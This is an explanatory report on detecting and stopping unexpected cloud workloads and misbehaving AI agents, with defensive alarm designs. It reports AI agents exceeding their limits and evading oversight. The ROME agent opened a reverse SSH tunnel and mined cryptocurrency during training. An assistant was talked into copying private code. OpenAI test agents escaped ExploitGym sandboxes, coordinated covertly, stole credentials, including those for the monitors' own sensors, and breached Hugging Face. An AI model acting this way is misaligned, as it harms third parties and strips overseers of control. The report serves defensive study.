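AWS's audit log has an average delay of about five minutes, and Microsoft's can take as long as 20. An alarm on the number of calls per minute could have kept the loss to a few thousand dollars if somebody had acted on it immediately. A spending cap that automatically stops the calls would work even if nobody was awake to respond.

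The question about declared work fits this case best of the six. There was only one agent, and it was presumably approved and declared, but making 250 calls a minute while its transactions failed to go through was not accounting work. The published account doesn't include the purpose of the calls or how the company noticed them.

Accidents like this cause a good part of the damage that agents do. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 344 verified cases between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Cyera sells data security, and its cases come from public reports, which probably over-represent dramatic failures. The figures can't show how common such accidents are, but they suggest that ruling out an intruder isn't enough reason to close an alert.

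### Counting the steps in a chain

AWS can stop some loops without a baseline or an engineer. Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, in *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, explain how, using a shop's order system as an example. A function takes an order from one queue, processes it, and should put the result in a second queue. Someone enters the wrong queue name, so the function puts the result in the first queue, which triggers the function again.

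Each message carries a header with a "Lineage" field, which holds a short code for the function and the number of times the function has run because of the same original event. When the function sends a message, AWS's programming library adds one to that number and passes it along. After about 16 runs, Lambda blocks the next one and returns an error. The queue keeps retrying until it reaches its limit, then moves the message to a separate queue for failures if the company has set one up. AWS turns this protection on by default and doesn't charge for it.

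The counter distinguishes a loop from heavy legitimate traffic very well. A ticket sale may trigger 10,000 runs, but each has a count of one because each comes from a different customer. A loop triggered by a single message reaches a count of 16 within moments.

The loop detector misses loops that pass through services it doesn't support, such as AWS's database DynamoDB, and loops in functions that use an old version of the programming library. It can also stop legitimate work. A function that fetches one page of results and then queues a request for the next page is an intended loop, but the detector would stop it after about 16 pages. When a function reads messages in batches, the highest count applies to the whole batch, so harmless messages can get stuck along with the looping one.

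AWS (2026) announced in August that the protection now covers all its commercial regions, and noted that owners of intended loops can switch it off. Doing so also removes the count of runs Lambda has stopped. Companies should set an alarm on that count, because Lambda publishes it immediately, while the email and dashboard notices can take up to 3.5 hours.

A counter like this measures how long a chain is but not how widely it branches. If every run sent two messages, each with its own count, there could be 65,535 runs before all the branches reached 16. Wednesday's sub-agents are only three steps from release-checker, so a limit of 16 would not have affected them. Agent platforms that use such a counter need a much lower depth limit and a limit on the total number of agents per job. They should also store the count in the credentials they issue, because an agent that writes its own requests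 could leave out a header carrying the count.

The counter would also miss Tuesday's retry loop, because the script sends a new request each time, so every chain is one step long. Counting pods per job identifier would catch the loop, and counting an agent's calls per task would catch the accounting agent.

### When the intended workload does something else

A deployment can have the right number of machines, in the right place, with an owner who vouches for them, and still do something nobody wanted. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports such a case from the training of ROME, an AI agent whose developers used Alibaba Cloud servers. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that is rewarded.

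Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed it starting the actions that produced the traffic.

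In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts inside the network and lets someone outside send commands back through it, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop it. The agent also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the paper, neither action was part of any task, and the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning.

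The account comes from ROME's developers, who don't say how much GPU time the mining took, how many episodes were involved, or whether it earned anything. Their claim about the cause is an interpretation. The matching times alone would also fit a malicious program that the agent had accidentally downloaded and run. The logs are better evidence, but the paper doesn't reproduce the commands, so readers can't rule out that explanation.

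If the account is accurate, the answers to five of the six questions would have been reassuring. The servers were part of an approved training run, their number wasn't growing, and the team would have confirmed to anyone who called that the servers were its own. Only checking the servers' activity against their declared work would have revealed the mining. Even then, measuring GPU utilization would not have been enough, because training and mining both keep a GPU busy. The developers say they first noticed the problem through the firewall, not the training curves.

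A company can prepare for this by listing, in the declared state, the outside addresses each workload needs to contact. A training server might need little beyond a data store and a software library. Software could then compare the network flow records with that list and raise an alarm at the first connection to a mining service, without anyone needing to know what the GPUs were calculating.

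## Attacks that use a legitimate identity

A program using build-runner's access key signs each request with the key, and the cloud provider checks the signature. A correct signature proves only that the sender had the key. The sender could be the company's build system, an agent that borrowed the key or an intruder who found a copy. The provider gives all three the same permissions, and in each case the log shows a successful request from build-runner.

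Copies of credentials can be easy to find. In a security test that the firm Irregular ran in May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies. *Gemini hacked three companies*, a commentary column in SC Media, says that in two of the break-ins Gemini used a working credential from a public code repository. The column also cites GitGuardian, which counted 28.65 million new credentials and other secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

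### Theft, takeover and persuasion

An intruder can copy a credential and use it from another computer, or take over a program that already holds one. An AI agent can also misuse its own permissions because somebody has persuaded it to, without any theft or break-in. The records differ from normal in different places:

| Record | Stolen credential used from outside | Workload taken over from within | Agent persuaded to misuse its permissions |
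|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | Usually new | Normal | Normal |
| Processes on the workload's machine | Nothing that could have sent the requests | New programs, or familiar ones with an unusual parent | Usually normal |
| Cloud audit log | Often first-time actions, regions or machine types | Actions that the workload's own code never performs | Permitted actions in an unusual order or amount |
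| Agent platform log | No task that explains the requests | No tool call that explains the requests | Tool calls that don't fit the assigned task |

The process records can show whether a key was stolen. If the cloud audit log shows a request from build-runner at 02:40, and no program on the build server could have sent it, somebody else has the key.

Thieves often use stolen credentials to call AI models at the victim's expense. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant handled several such cases in 2026. Charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst. In one case, a botnet made millions of calls in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the leaked credentials it was using. A botnet usually sends its requests from many addresses, so it would help to count the addresses that use each credential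 in an hour. A program that runs on one server should use only one or two addresses.

When an attacker takes over a session from inside the user's own computer, the source address doesn't change. In its September 2026 report, Mandiant describes an intruder who hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a package that the intruder had poisoned. Once installed, the package stole the developer's GitHub tokens, and the intruder released a worm into about 100 of the company's code repositories. The attack began in the developer's own session and on their own computer. Process records could show a newly installed package reading stored tokens, and the repository log could show one identity changing about 100 repositories.

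Exempting AI tools from security checks can make a takeover harder to detect. SiliconANGLE describes DUSTMAKER, a program that steals credentials and puts its files in the hidden project folders that AI coding tools use. A security team that excludes those folders from its scans would miss it.

One kind of attack can also lead to another. The tokens stolen from the developer's computer would work from anywhere, so the same incident could continue as an ordinary case of stolen credentials.

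### Storm-2949

In May 2026, Microsoft described an intruder it calls Storm-2949, who started with a few employees' accounts and reached an organisation's production systems mostly by using ordinary administrative features of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft mentions no new virtual machines, so alarms on machine creation would presumably not have gone off.

The intruder began with self-service password reset, which lets employees who forget a password set a new one after confirming their identity, for example on their phone. Microsoft believes the intruder started resets for chosen employees, including IT staff and senior leaders, and tricked them into approving the prompts. The intruder then registered a different phone for approvals, which locked the employee out. The intruder also used a script to list the organisation's users and applications, and took over three more accounts in the same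 way as the first.

Some of these accounts had powerful roles in Azure. One was the owner of a key vault, a store for passwords and other secrets. In four minutes, the intruder changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. Microsoft believes these included the credentials for the main production application, which the intruder had already tried and failed to enter.

The table pairs the main features with alerts from Microsoft's security product, Defender:

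| Feature | Ordinary purpose | Storm-2949's use | Relevant Defender alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | Helps employees who are locked out | Took over accounts | Suspicious new device for approving logins |
| Web-app publishing profile | Lets developers deploy an application | Obtained credentials for secondary applications | High-risk request for credentials |
| Key vault access settings | Control who can read secrets | Read dozens of secrets | Policy change followed by secret access |
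| Database firewall | Limits which addresses can connect | Let the intruder connect and copy data | Login from an unusual location |
| Storage keys and network rules | Control access to stored files | Downloaded large amounts of data | Unusual amount of data extracted |
| Run Command | Runs a script on a virtual machine | Weakened antivirus software and installed a remote-access tool | Suspicious use of Run Command |

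Microsoft says that Defender raised multiple alerts and linked them into incidents, which helped analysts reconstruct the attack. Microsoft lists the alerts that apply to each stage but does not say when each one went off or how quickly anyone responded. Downloads from storage continued for several days, so any early alerts did not end the attack quickly.

After copying the database, the intruder deleted the firewall rules that had allowed the connection. A nightly comparison with the declared state might therefore find nothing wrong, but the audit log would still show that somebody had opened the firewall and closed it again.

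Failed requests were another warning. The intruder used Run Command to request secrets from the vault under a virtual machine's own identity. The request failed because that identity had no permission to read them. If the machine had never needed the vault, a single refusal would have been worth investigating. With broader permissions, the request would have succeeded and looked much more like routine work.

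### Machines that last a few hours

Other intruders do create machines, but too few in any one place to be detected by counting them. *Cloud shadows* (Pranavahebbar, 2025) describes a campaign that Microsoft had followed since June 2025. The attackers took over student and pay-as-you-go Azure accounts, which often had weak passwords, no second login step and no security monitoring. They started virtual machines, ran them for three hours to two days, and then deleted them.

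The attackers reached 35 Azure tenants (separate customer environments with their own user directories) from one machine and started 154 virtual machines. They used 86 of these for password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They targeted nearly 1.9 million users and got into more than 51,000 accounts.

If the 154 machines were spread evenly, each tenant had about four. An alarm set at 25 new machines an hour would not have gone off, but an alert on the first machine a student account creates might have.

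Many alerts went off, but people often dismissed them because the traffic came from Azure addresses. In its earlier account of mining attacks, Microsoft had advised companies to list the addresses of their own machines and treat a successful login from any other Azure address as suspicious. A cloud provider's address shows who owns the computer but not who is using it, because anyone can rent one or break into one.

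The attackers also requested larger quotas, including 960 processor cores for one family of virtual machines. A company that rarely asks for more quota can set an alert on every request. According to Microsoft, intruders have raised quotas up to a month before starting any machines, so an alert could leave plenty of time to act.

### The first ten minutes of a mining attack

In November 2025, the miners were running within ten minutes, so the useful warnings were the ones that came before the first machine launched. AWS reports that the attackers used the stolen credentials from an unusual network and location, then made requests that were unusual for the account.

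The attackers' trial requests for machines were a more specific sign. AWS recommends an alert on these requests for any company that doesn't normally make them. Even with the usual log delay, the alert could arrive before mining starts, but only an automatic response is likely to be fast enough to prevent it.

The attackers first created dozens of clusters on Amazon's container service, ECS, in some cases more than 50, and set up services of ten containers with 16 virtual processors each. Fifty clusters running one such service each would have 500 containers and 8,000 virtual processors, if quotas allowed it. These containers ran on machines that AWS manages, so an alarm that counted only the customer's new virtual machines would have missed them. AWS advises customers to watch for unusual processor requests in the settings for new containers.

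The attackers created the 14 autoscaling groups only after this. Once the groups had used up their quota, the attackers requested more machines directly. They also created a function that anyone on the internet could call without logging in. Finally, they created a new user with a password, an access key and full access to Amazon's email service. AWS thinks they planned to send phishing emails.

The new user starts with no history, and only the request that created it connects it to the stolen credential. A company that tracks each identity separately may investigate the stolen one and overlook the new one. The new user's record should therefore include the identity that created it, so that suspicion about either one extends to both.

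AWS says that GuardDuty linked the unusual login, the changes in the account and the contact with mining services into one critical alert. AWS also says its product worked well at every stage, but gives no false alarm rate. Linking the signals still makes sense, because a new container cluster or a login from a hotel could be harmless, while the combination of a login from an unknown network, a series of trial requests and fifty clusters in ten minutes has very few innocent explanations.

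### The assistant that copied private code

The company assistant that Mandiant tricked with a story about an authorised exercise was approved software whose job was to manage code repositories and the systems that build and deploy the code. According to Help Net Security, the company's controls let the assistant copy code to the testers' repository because it was on GitHub, an approved domain.

An intruder can have an account on the same approved domain as the company. Network flow records show an address and a number of bytes, so an upload to the testers' repository would look much like an upload to the company's own. To identify the destination account, the company would need the agent platform's log of tool calls or a gateway that can inspect the requests. The company should approve specific GitHub accounts, not just the domain.

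The testers had supplied the access token for the upload, so GitHub would record it under their account. The company's repository log would probably show only the assistant reading code, which was part of its job. Better warning signs would be the assistant using a token the company never issued, or reading many sensitive repositories for one task and then sending out a similar amount of data.

Help Net Security doesn't report whether any alarm went off, so the test shows that an approved agent can misuse its access but not how hard this is to detect. The result was not isolated. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher, who leads Mandiant's consulting business, says that in several tests his team tricked its way in and then had authorised AI systems do the rest, including stealing data and changing policies. He also describes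 systems where an attacker could relabel sensitive data so that leak-prevention tools would let it through. Relabelling data shortly before a large transfer should therefore raise an alert, even if the agent has permission to do both.

### Building the alarms

The company can start with a profile of what each identity normally does, based on the last few months of logs and checked with the owner. Build-runner's might look like this:

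| What to record | Normal for build-runner | Worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Starts and deletes test machines | Creates a user or changes permissions |
| Source | The build server | Any other machine |
| Software sending the requests | The company's build system | A general-purpose script |
| Machine types | Four processors, no GPU | A GPU, or 48 processors |
| Secrets | One token for downloading code | Any other secret |

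First-seen rules can watch every row, but a new source deserves the most attention because a build server, unlike a person, stays in one place. The alarm works best if the profile names the server itself and not the cloud provider or region, because attackers may use the same provider. In the Azure campaign, their traffic came from the provider's own addresses. Intruders can also work from inside the victim's cloud. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one who ran a group of AI agents there, so their traffic used the victim's legitimate addresses. In less than six hours, the agents harvested thousands of other organisations' credentials.

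An alarm on new sources can't detect a hijacked build server, because the source hasn't changed. The company also needs to link events that look normal on their own. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says that an outside attacker using an agent may behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He recommends looking at what happened before and after an attempted access. An intruder often has to gain more permissions or move to another system before reaching the data, and those steps leave records.

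Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 200 register a new phone for login approvals each month. Employees also change the access settings of key vaults 40 times a month. An alarm on every one of these events would produce 240 alerts a month. The company could raise an alarm only when someone changes a vault's settings within 24 hours after registering a phone, as an intruder like Storm-2949 might. An employee has about a 0.33% chance of having registered a phone in any given 24 hours (200 / 2,000 / 30). If the events are unrelated, this rule would produce about 0.13 false alarms a month (40 × 0.0033), or one every seven or eight months.

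The real number would be higher because some events naturally happen together. A new administrator may get a phone and start changing vault settings on the same day. But even ten times as many false alarms would be about one a month, and a call to the employee through a known number could resolve each one.

Pranavahebbar publishes a search that works on the same principle. It finds high-risk logins and then looks for the same user creating machines, changing roles or setting up machine-learning workspaces in the next two hours. It would miss an intruder who waits until the next day. It would also lose track of an intruder who switches identity, because it matches events by username. In the Azure campaign, the attackers switched from a stolen user account to a guest account they had added. A group of machines created by the stolen account lasted no more than three hours, while a group created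 by the guest account lasted a full day. Tracing the guest account back to the stolen account would connect the two groups.

The remaining alarms should trigger on outcomes, such as reading a secret, creating a credential or sending out a large amount of data, even when a trusted program is responsible. When Storm-2949 used Run Command, Azure's own software started the script on the virtual machine. A rule that exempted everything launched by that software would have missed the attempt to read the vault. An alert on any unusual request to the vault would not depend on what had started the script.

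Outcome alarms can also be noisy, because applications read secrets all day. Recording which secrets each workload normally needs, and how many it reads at once, helps distinguish routine reads from suspicious ones. It is normal for a web application to read the same two secrets every time it starts, but dozens of secrets read in four minutes, just after a change to the vault's settings, are a good reason to alert someone immediately.

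### Identity controls that make alarms clearer

These alarms work badly when several programs share an identity. Suppose one agent reads code and another reads customer records, both through the same account. The account's profile includes both, so nothing looks unusual if the coding agent starts reading customer records. With one identity per agent, the first such request stands out. If each running instance also gets its own identifier, investigators can tell which copy made the request.

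Separate identities also make it easier to set limits, because a company has to know which agent is acting to enforce those limits. Brian Golumbeck of the technology company Optiv tells IT Brew that a company should stop an agent that attempts something outside its scope, or ask someone to decide.

Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. A token that expires after 30 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in old code, whereas many of the secrets in GitGuardian's figures had worked for years. AWS recommends temporary credentials for this reason. But the miners needed only ten minutes, and they also created a user with a permanent key. A company that has moved to temporary credentials can set an alarm on every new permanent one, since there should be very few.

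Temporary credentials also don't help if an intruder controls the system that requests them. In many companies, the build service confirms each job's identity to the cloud provider, commonly through a standard called OpenID Connect, and the provider then issues a temporary credential. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who abused this arrangement and went from a developer's local environment to full administrative access in less than 72 hours. Each credential would have been new and correctly issued, so the defender would have had to notice something unusual about the job that requested it, such as an unfamiliar repository or a request for a more powerful role than usual.

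When an agent works for someone, its log entries should name both the agent and the person. Otherwise the log omits either the agent's part, as with coding assistants, or who assigned the task. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, lets a token name both. The company can then limit the agent to actions that both the agent and the person are allowed to perform, and compare each action with the agent's own profile.

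### Proving which code is running

Attestation is proof of which code is running and where. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, provides a common format for identities based on such proof, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. SPIRE works in several steps:

1. A SPIRE program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
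2. When a workload asks for an identity, that program checks details such as its user account, its Kubernetes service account and the image it runs from.
3. If the details match a rule that the company has registered, the workload receives a short-lived certificate and a private key to use with it.
4. SPIRE renews the certificate before it expires, as long as the workload still matches the rule.

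The workload doesn't need a password or permanent key to begin with, so a developer can't leave one in a public repository. Attestation also helps with an agent that copies its whole folder to another computer. The copy may include the current certificate and key, but it can't get new ones when they expire if the new computer isn't registered. A failed request from an unknown machine would be a useful alert.

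How much the certificate proves depends on the rules. If a rule checks only the image and the service account, any pod with both will receive the identity. GPT-4o's unwanted copies in the Shanghai experiment ran from the approved image, so they could have qualified too. SPIRE identifies processes, not the agent instances inside them, so the agent platform has to distinguish between instances that share a process.

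A hijacked workload can also pass attestation. SPIRE can check the executable file that a process started from, but many agents are written in Python, and their executable may be the standard Python interpreter. If an intruder makes the approved program load malicious code after it starts, the file still matches.

Attestation cannot show that approved code is doing the right task. Mandiant's testers misled the assistant about its task without changing its program or moving it to another machine, so certificates issued before and after the conversation could have been equally valid. A company could approve an agent's starting prompt in the same way as its image, but it can't approve in advance every message, web page and document the agent will read. To find out whether copying the repositories was part of the job, someone has to compare the agent's tool calls with its assigned task and, if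 they don't match, ask the person who assigned it.

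## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: which alarms fired and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company whose public model library some of Palisade's agents had used. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of the incident, so we can compare what their alarms detected with how people responded.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI, an internal research model it never meant to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. They escaped the test environment and went looking for those solutions, working through many short-lived sandboxes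 (isolated environments for running code).

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions that investigators recovered, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. According to the security company SecureLayer7, the agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

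### Many agents, but no proven copying

OpenAI had deliberately started many agents in separate evaluation runs. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, and when one obtained a credential, others could use it, so the number of attackers could rise without any agent copying itself. METR (2026), which independently investigated the models' behaviour, describes this as agents coordinating a hack over several days.

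One part of the intrusion resembles self-replication, but the evidence shows only that control software spread. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes a "self-respawning fleet" on eleven of Hugging Face's nodes, so deleting a single pod would probably not have removed the intruder. OpenAI describes the program that its agents put on Hugging Face's machines as a script that fetched commands and sent back results. Nothing in its report suggests that the agents moved a model's weights or set up a working agent on those machines.

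OpenAI and noze measure the spread in different units. OpenAI says its agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. noze counts eleven nodes, and both counts can be right because one node can run several workers.

The agents also joined Hugging Face's private network, which links the company's machines wherever they are. OpenAI doesn't say how many devices were involved. Tailscale (2026), which supplies the network, writes that the intruder used one stolen, reusable key to enrol 181 nodes over several days. noze instead says the intruder reached 181 enrolled devices. Tailscale's version is more credible, since Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) also describes 181 enrolments, each with a random name and a new address. There may have been fewer than 181 separate machines, because one sandbox could have enrolled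 more than once.

Each enrolment is much like a creation event, but it appears in the private network's log, not the cloud provider's. The stolen key gave every new device the label and access of a machine used for automated testing. Such machines join and leave the network all day, so 181 of them might not look unusual. Tailscale suggests checking whether a new device with that label has an address in the expected range, which could have exposed the first outside sandbox.

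The intruder had also switched off reporting on its own side of the private network. If the company has turned on network flow logs, the machine at the other end still records the connection. Tailscale recommends an alarm for connections that only one end has reported.

### The warnings in order

The table combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's account. Times are in UTC.

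| Date | What appeared | Who noticed | What followed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | A team inside OpenAI | OpenAI reports no action at the time. It took the service involved offline 40 days later |
| 27 June | A scan of network ports in the research environment | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Responders investigated, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop. The service went offline 8 days later |
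| 5 July | An outage caused by the agents' traffic, then signs that they had taken over the service | OpenAI's monitoring, then its responders | OpenAI took the service offline the same day and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Signals from several security tools | Hugging Face's monitoring | Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July, within 58 hours of their first theft of data from a worker. Its disclosure gives no alert times |
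| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement | OpenAI | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It found its own connection to the intrusion 4 days after the announcement |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual requests from identities belonging to the research environment | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, after 5 hours 34 minutes |
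| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service | OpenAI's responders | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and blocked new ExploitGym runs the same day |

OpenAI is the source for the history of its alerts. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR's independent investigation did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident.

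As far as the companies describe them, these alarms came from signs such as a port scan, an outage and odd requests, and none came from counting new workloads, even though the agents created pods, accounts and network devices.

### Three warnings before the break-in

The alarm of 27 June detected the scan. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff then let the run continue.

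OpenAI doesn't explain that decision. One plausible reason is that the activity came from an approved evaluation whose purpose was to attack software, so some hostile-looking traffic was to be expected. Staff would have had to check whether this traffic was part of the declared work, and scanning OpenAI's research network presumably wasn't.

The outage a week later got a stronger response. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. OpenAI removed a shared credential, blocked the weak points that the agents had used, and had a rebuilt service running by 01:16 the next morning. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again. The next night, an agent exploited a different weakness to break through the rebuilt service's network controls.

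OpenAI had repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but incident response leaders did not know about it or see why it mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI has since changed how staff handle uncertain alarms. Monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions can page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, responders would have been expected to pause the 27 June run, because they had confirmed that the scan was real.

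OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is less convincing, because an incident is easier to recognise after studying it and Anthropic's similar monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. A page would also have achieved little if the person answering it had again let the run continue.

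No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer. A company could therefore look more closely at any agent that has run for a long time without finishing its task.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alarm that finally exposed OpenAI's part in the intrusion concerned a later attack, on OpenAI's own systems. Between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, the agents got a long way:

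| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine underneath their container |
| 16:35 | Agents create a pod with access to the machine's files |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
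| 17:11 | The pods that the agents created are deleted |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |

The pods in this sequence existed for about 36 minutes at most, so an hourly scan would have had at least a 40% chance of missing them. The theft of the sensor credentials is another reason to keep copies of logs in a separate account.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 23 July, staff reported that every workload using that family of research models had shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another version still in use, with little traffic. A company needs a complete list of an agent's running instances to be sure it has stopped them all.

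### How language-model triage joined the signals

Hugging Face uses a language model to help triage alerts, or sort them by urgency, and credits the correlation of scattered signals with revealing the intrusion. Its disclosure doesn't describe the design, but such systems generally work in three steps. Ordinary detection rules produce weak alerts. Software groups the alerts that share a machine, an identity or a period of time, and passes each group to a language model with some background on the systems involved. The model then judges whether the alerts fit together as one attack and how serious it would be.

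The events of Saturday 11 July show why grouping helps. At 16:07, a worker ran an intruder's command for the first time. At 19:53, according to noze, the intruder created a pod that could read the files of the machine it ran on, and at 21:23 a compromised node joined the private network. An engineer who saw these events separately might blame a faulty dataset, maintenance and a new test machine. Those explanations would be much less plausible if the engineer saw that all three events happened within about five hours and started from the same group of workers.

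Elastic, which sells detection software, offers a rule that assesses each machine's alerts separately and a product, Attack Discovery, that connects alerts across machines. Assessing each machine separately could have split the evidence among 41 workers.

Elastic demonstrated Attack Discovery by replaying the Hugging Face intrusion using public reports and mock data. The demonstration shows how the product would summarise such an attack, but it is weak evidence that the product would have picked out the real one from a company's ordinary traffic.

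### Why the alarm was not urgent

SANS, which trains security staff, writes that the early reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each too weak to escalate. The later accounts differ on how well the system combined its signals. According to noze, correlation was missing while the attack was under way, but TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the system connected the signals and failed to alert the on-call team. They agree that the evidence was there and that escalation failed.

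The agents entered on a Saturday, which made this worse, and 7,677 of the recovered actions (44%) date from that day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker.

Faster paging could have made a large difference. The first command ran at 16:07, and the agents did not get administrator rights across several clusters until 22:43. A responder paged within ten minutes of that first command would have had more than six hours to stop them.

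But the new arrangement pages people only for high-severity signals, so it will not help if the triage system again rates an attack too low. A company can reduce its dependence on the model's judgement by choosing a few outcomes that always page someone. Elastic's analysis picks out four that appear in this intrusion and similar ones:

- A worker starts a command shell or a download tool.
- A program collects credentials.
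- Someone uses those credentials, for instance to read secrets.
- A newly created program or one linked to an AI agent contacts an unusual destination.

The first of the four alerts might have gone off at 16:07. Some of the alerts will need tuning, because coding agents download software and contact new sites all day. Elastic advises companies to reduce false alarms by considering a machine's role and which program started another, but to keep alerts for all four outcomes on, even for approved agents.

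A fake credential can give a much clearer signal. The intruder read one store holding 136 production keys. If one of them had been a decoy that no legitimate program used, any attempt to use it would have suggested theft. SANS recommends decoys because agents can't easily tell them from real credentials, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

Hugging Face also introduced stricter admission controls. These are rules that Kubernetes applies to a request for a new pod after checking the sender's identity and permissions. They can block a request for a pod with access to the underlying machine's files, even from a valid account, and each blocked request can trigger an alarm. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't list the new rules. According to noze, Hugging Face also stopped pods from reaching the metadata address.

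### When hosted models refused to help

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first sent attack commands and other evidence to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did best in Anthropic's test on imitation Android devices, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. The investigators report doing in hours what would usually take days.

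The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that searching the logs without decoding them found only 25% of the secrets that investigators later recovered. If Hugging Face had relied on that search to decide which credentials to cancel, it could have left the other 75% working. It cancelled the credentials it knew about and began replacing others as a precaution.

According to SANS, the responders also had to sort through distracting material, namely agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malware. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", partly because defenders have much more evidence to interpret.

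Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check, before an incident, a capable model they can run themselves. It does not want providers to drop their safeguards. An agreement with a provider to lift the filters in an emergency might help too, but SANS warns against relying on such an agreement as the fallback and recommends a model the company has already tested.

### Signs that the operator was an agent

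Hugging Face's responders noticed several habits that looked more like an automated agent than a careful person. Elastic collected them in its analysis. Most have other possible explanations:

| Sign in the logs | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| The operator repeats an action that has already succeeded, sometimes seconds later | A script stuck in a retry loop |
| A skilled step comes just before a malformed or pointless command | A person copying commands from somebody else |
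| The operator takes a route that no person would choose | Badly designed automation |
| Searches contain the names of benchmark tasks | A research team running an evaluation |
| The input contains a lot of invented or incoherent text | The company's own AI agents |
| The operator leaves encryption keys behind | A careless intruder |

The repeated actions probably came from agents working in parallel or from one that had lost track of what it had done. The benchmark names were more informative because they showed what the agents were looking for.

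Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alarms, not as blocking rules by themselves. A company running hundreds of agents would see some of them every day, and an attacker could remove others by writing a better harness. The signs also don't identify who is responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face could tell that an agent system had attacked it but not which model the system used. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI four days later, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and they compared evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and one of OpenAI's server names appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation.

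This context is most useful after a stronger alarm, such as one for stolen secrets. If the logs also show the same command succeeding twice within seconds, the responder should expect several agents to be active and not assume that closing one session has ended the attack.

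## Stopping unexpected workloads without stopping the business

Deleting the forty machines as soon as the Sunday alarm goes off often fails because whatever created them is still running and replaces them. If a responder had deleted the November 2025 miners' 280 machines but left their autoscaling groups in place, the groups would have started 280 more. An agent can also replace what it loses. In the Shanghai removal experiment, some agents created a separate deployment that the removal process didn't touch.

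Deleting most of the copies also gains less time than it seems to. If copies double every 53 minutes and a responder removes 90% of them, their number recovers in about three hours.

### The order of the response

It is safer to stop the growth first and delete last:

1. Block the creation of new workloads.
2. Suspend the identity that created them, along with its sessions.
3. Isolate the workloads that are running.
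4. Preserve evidence.
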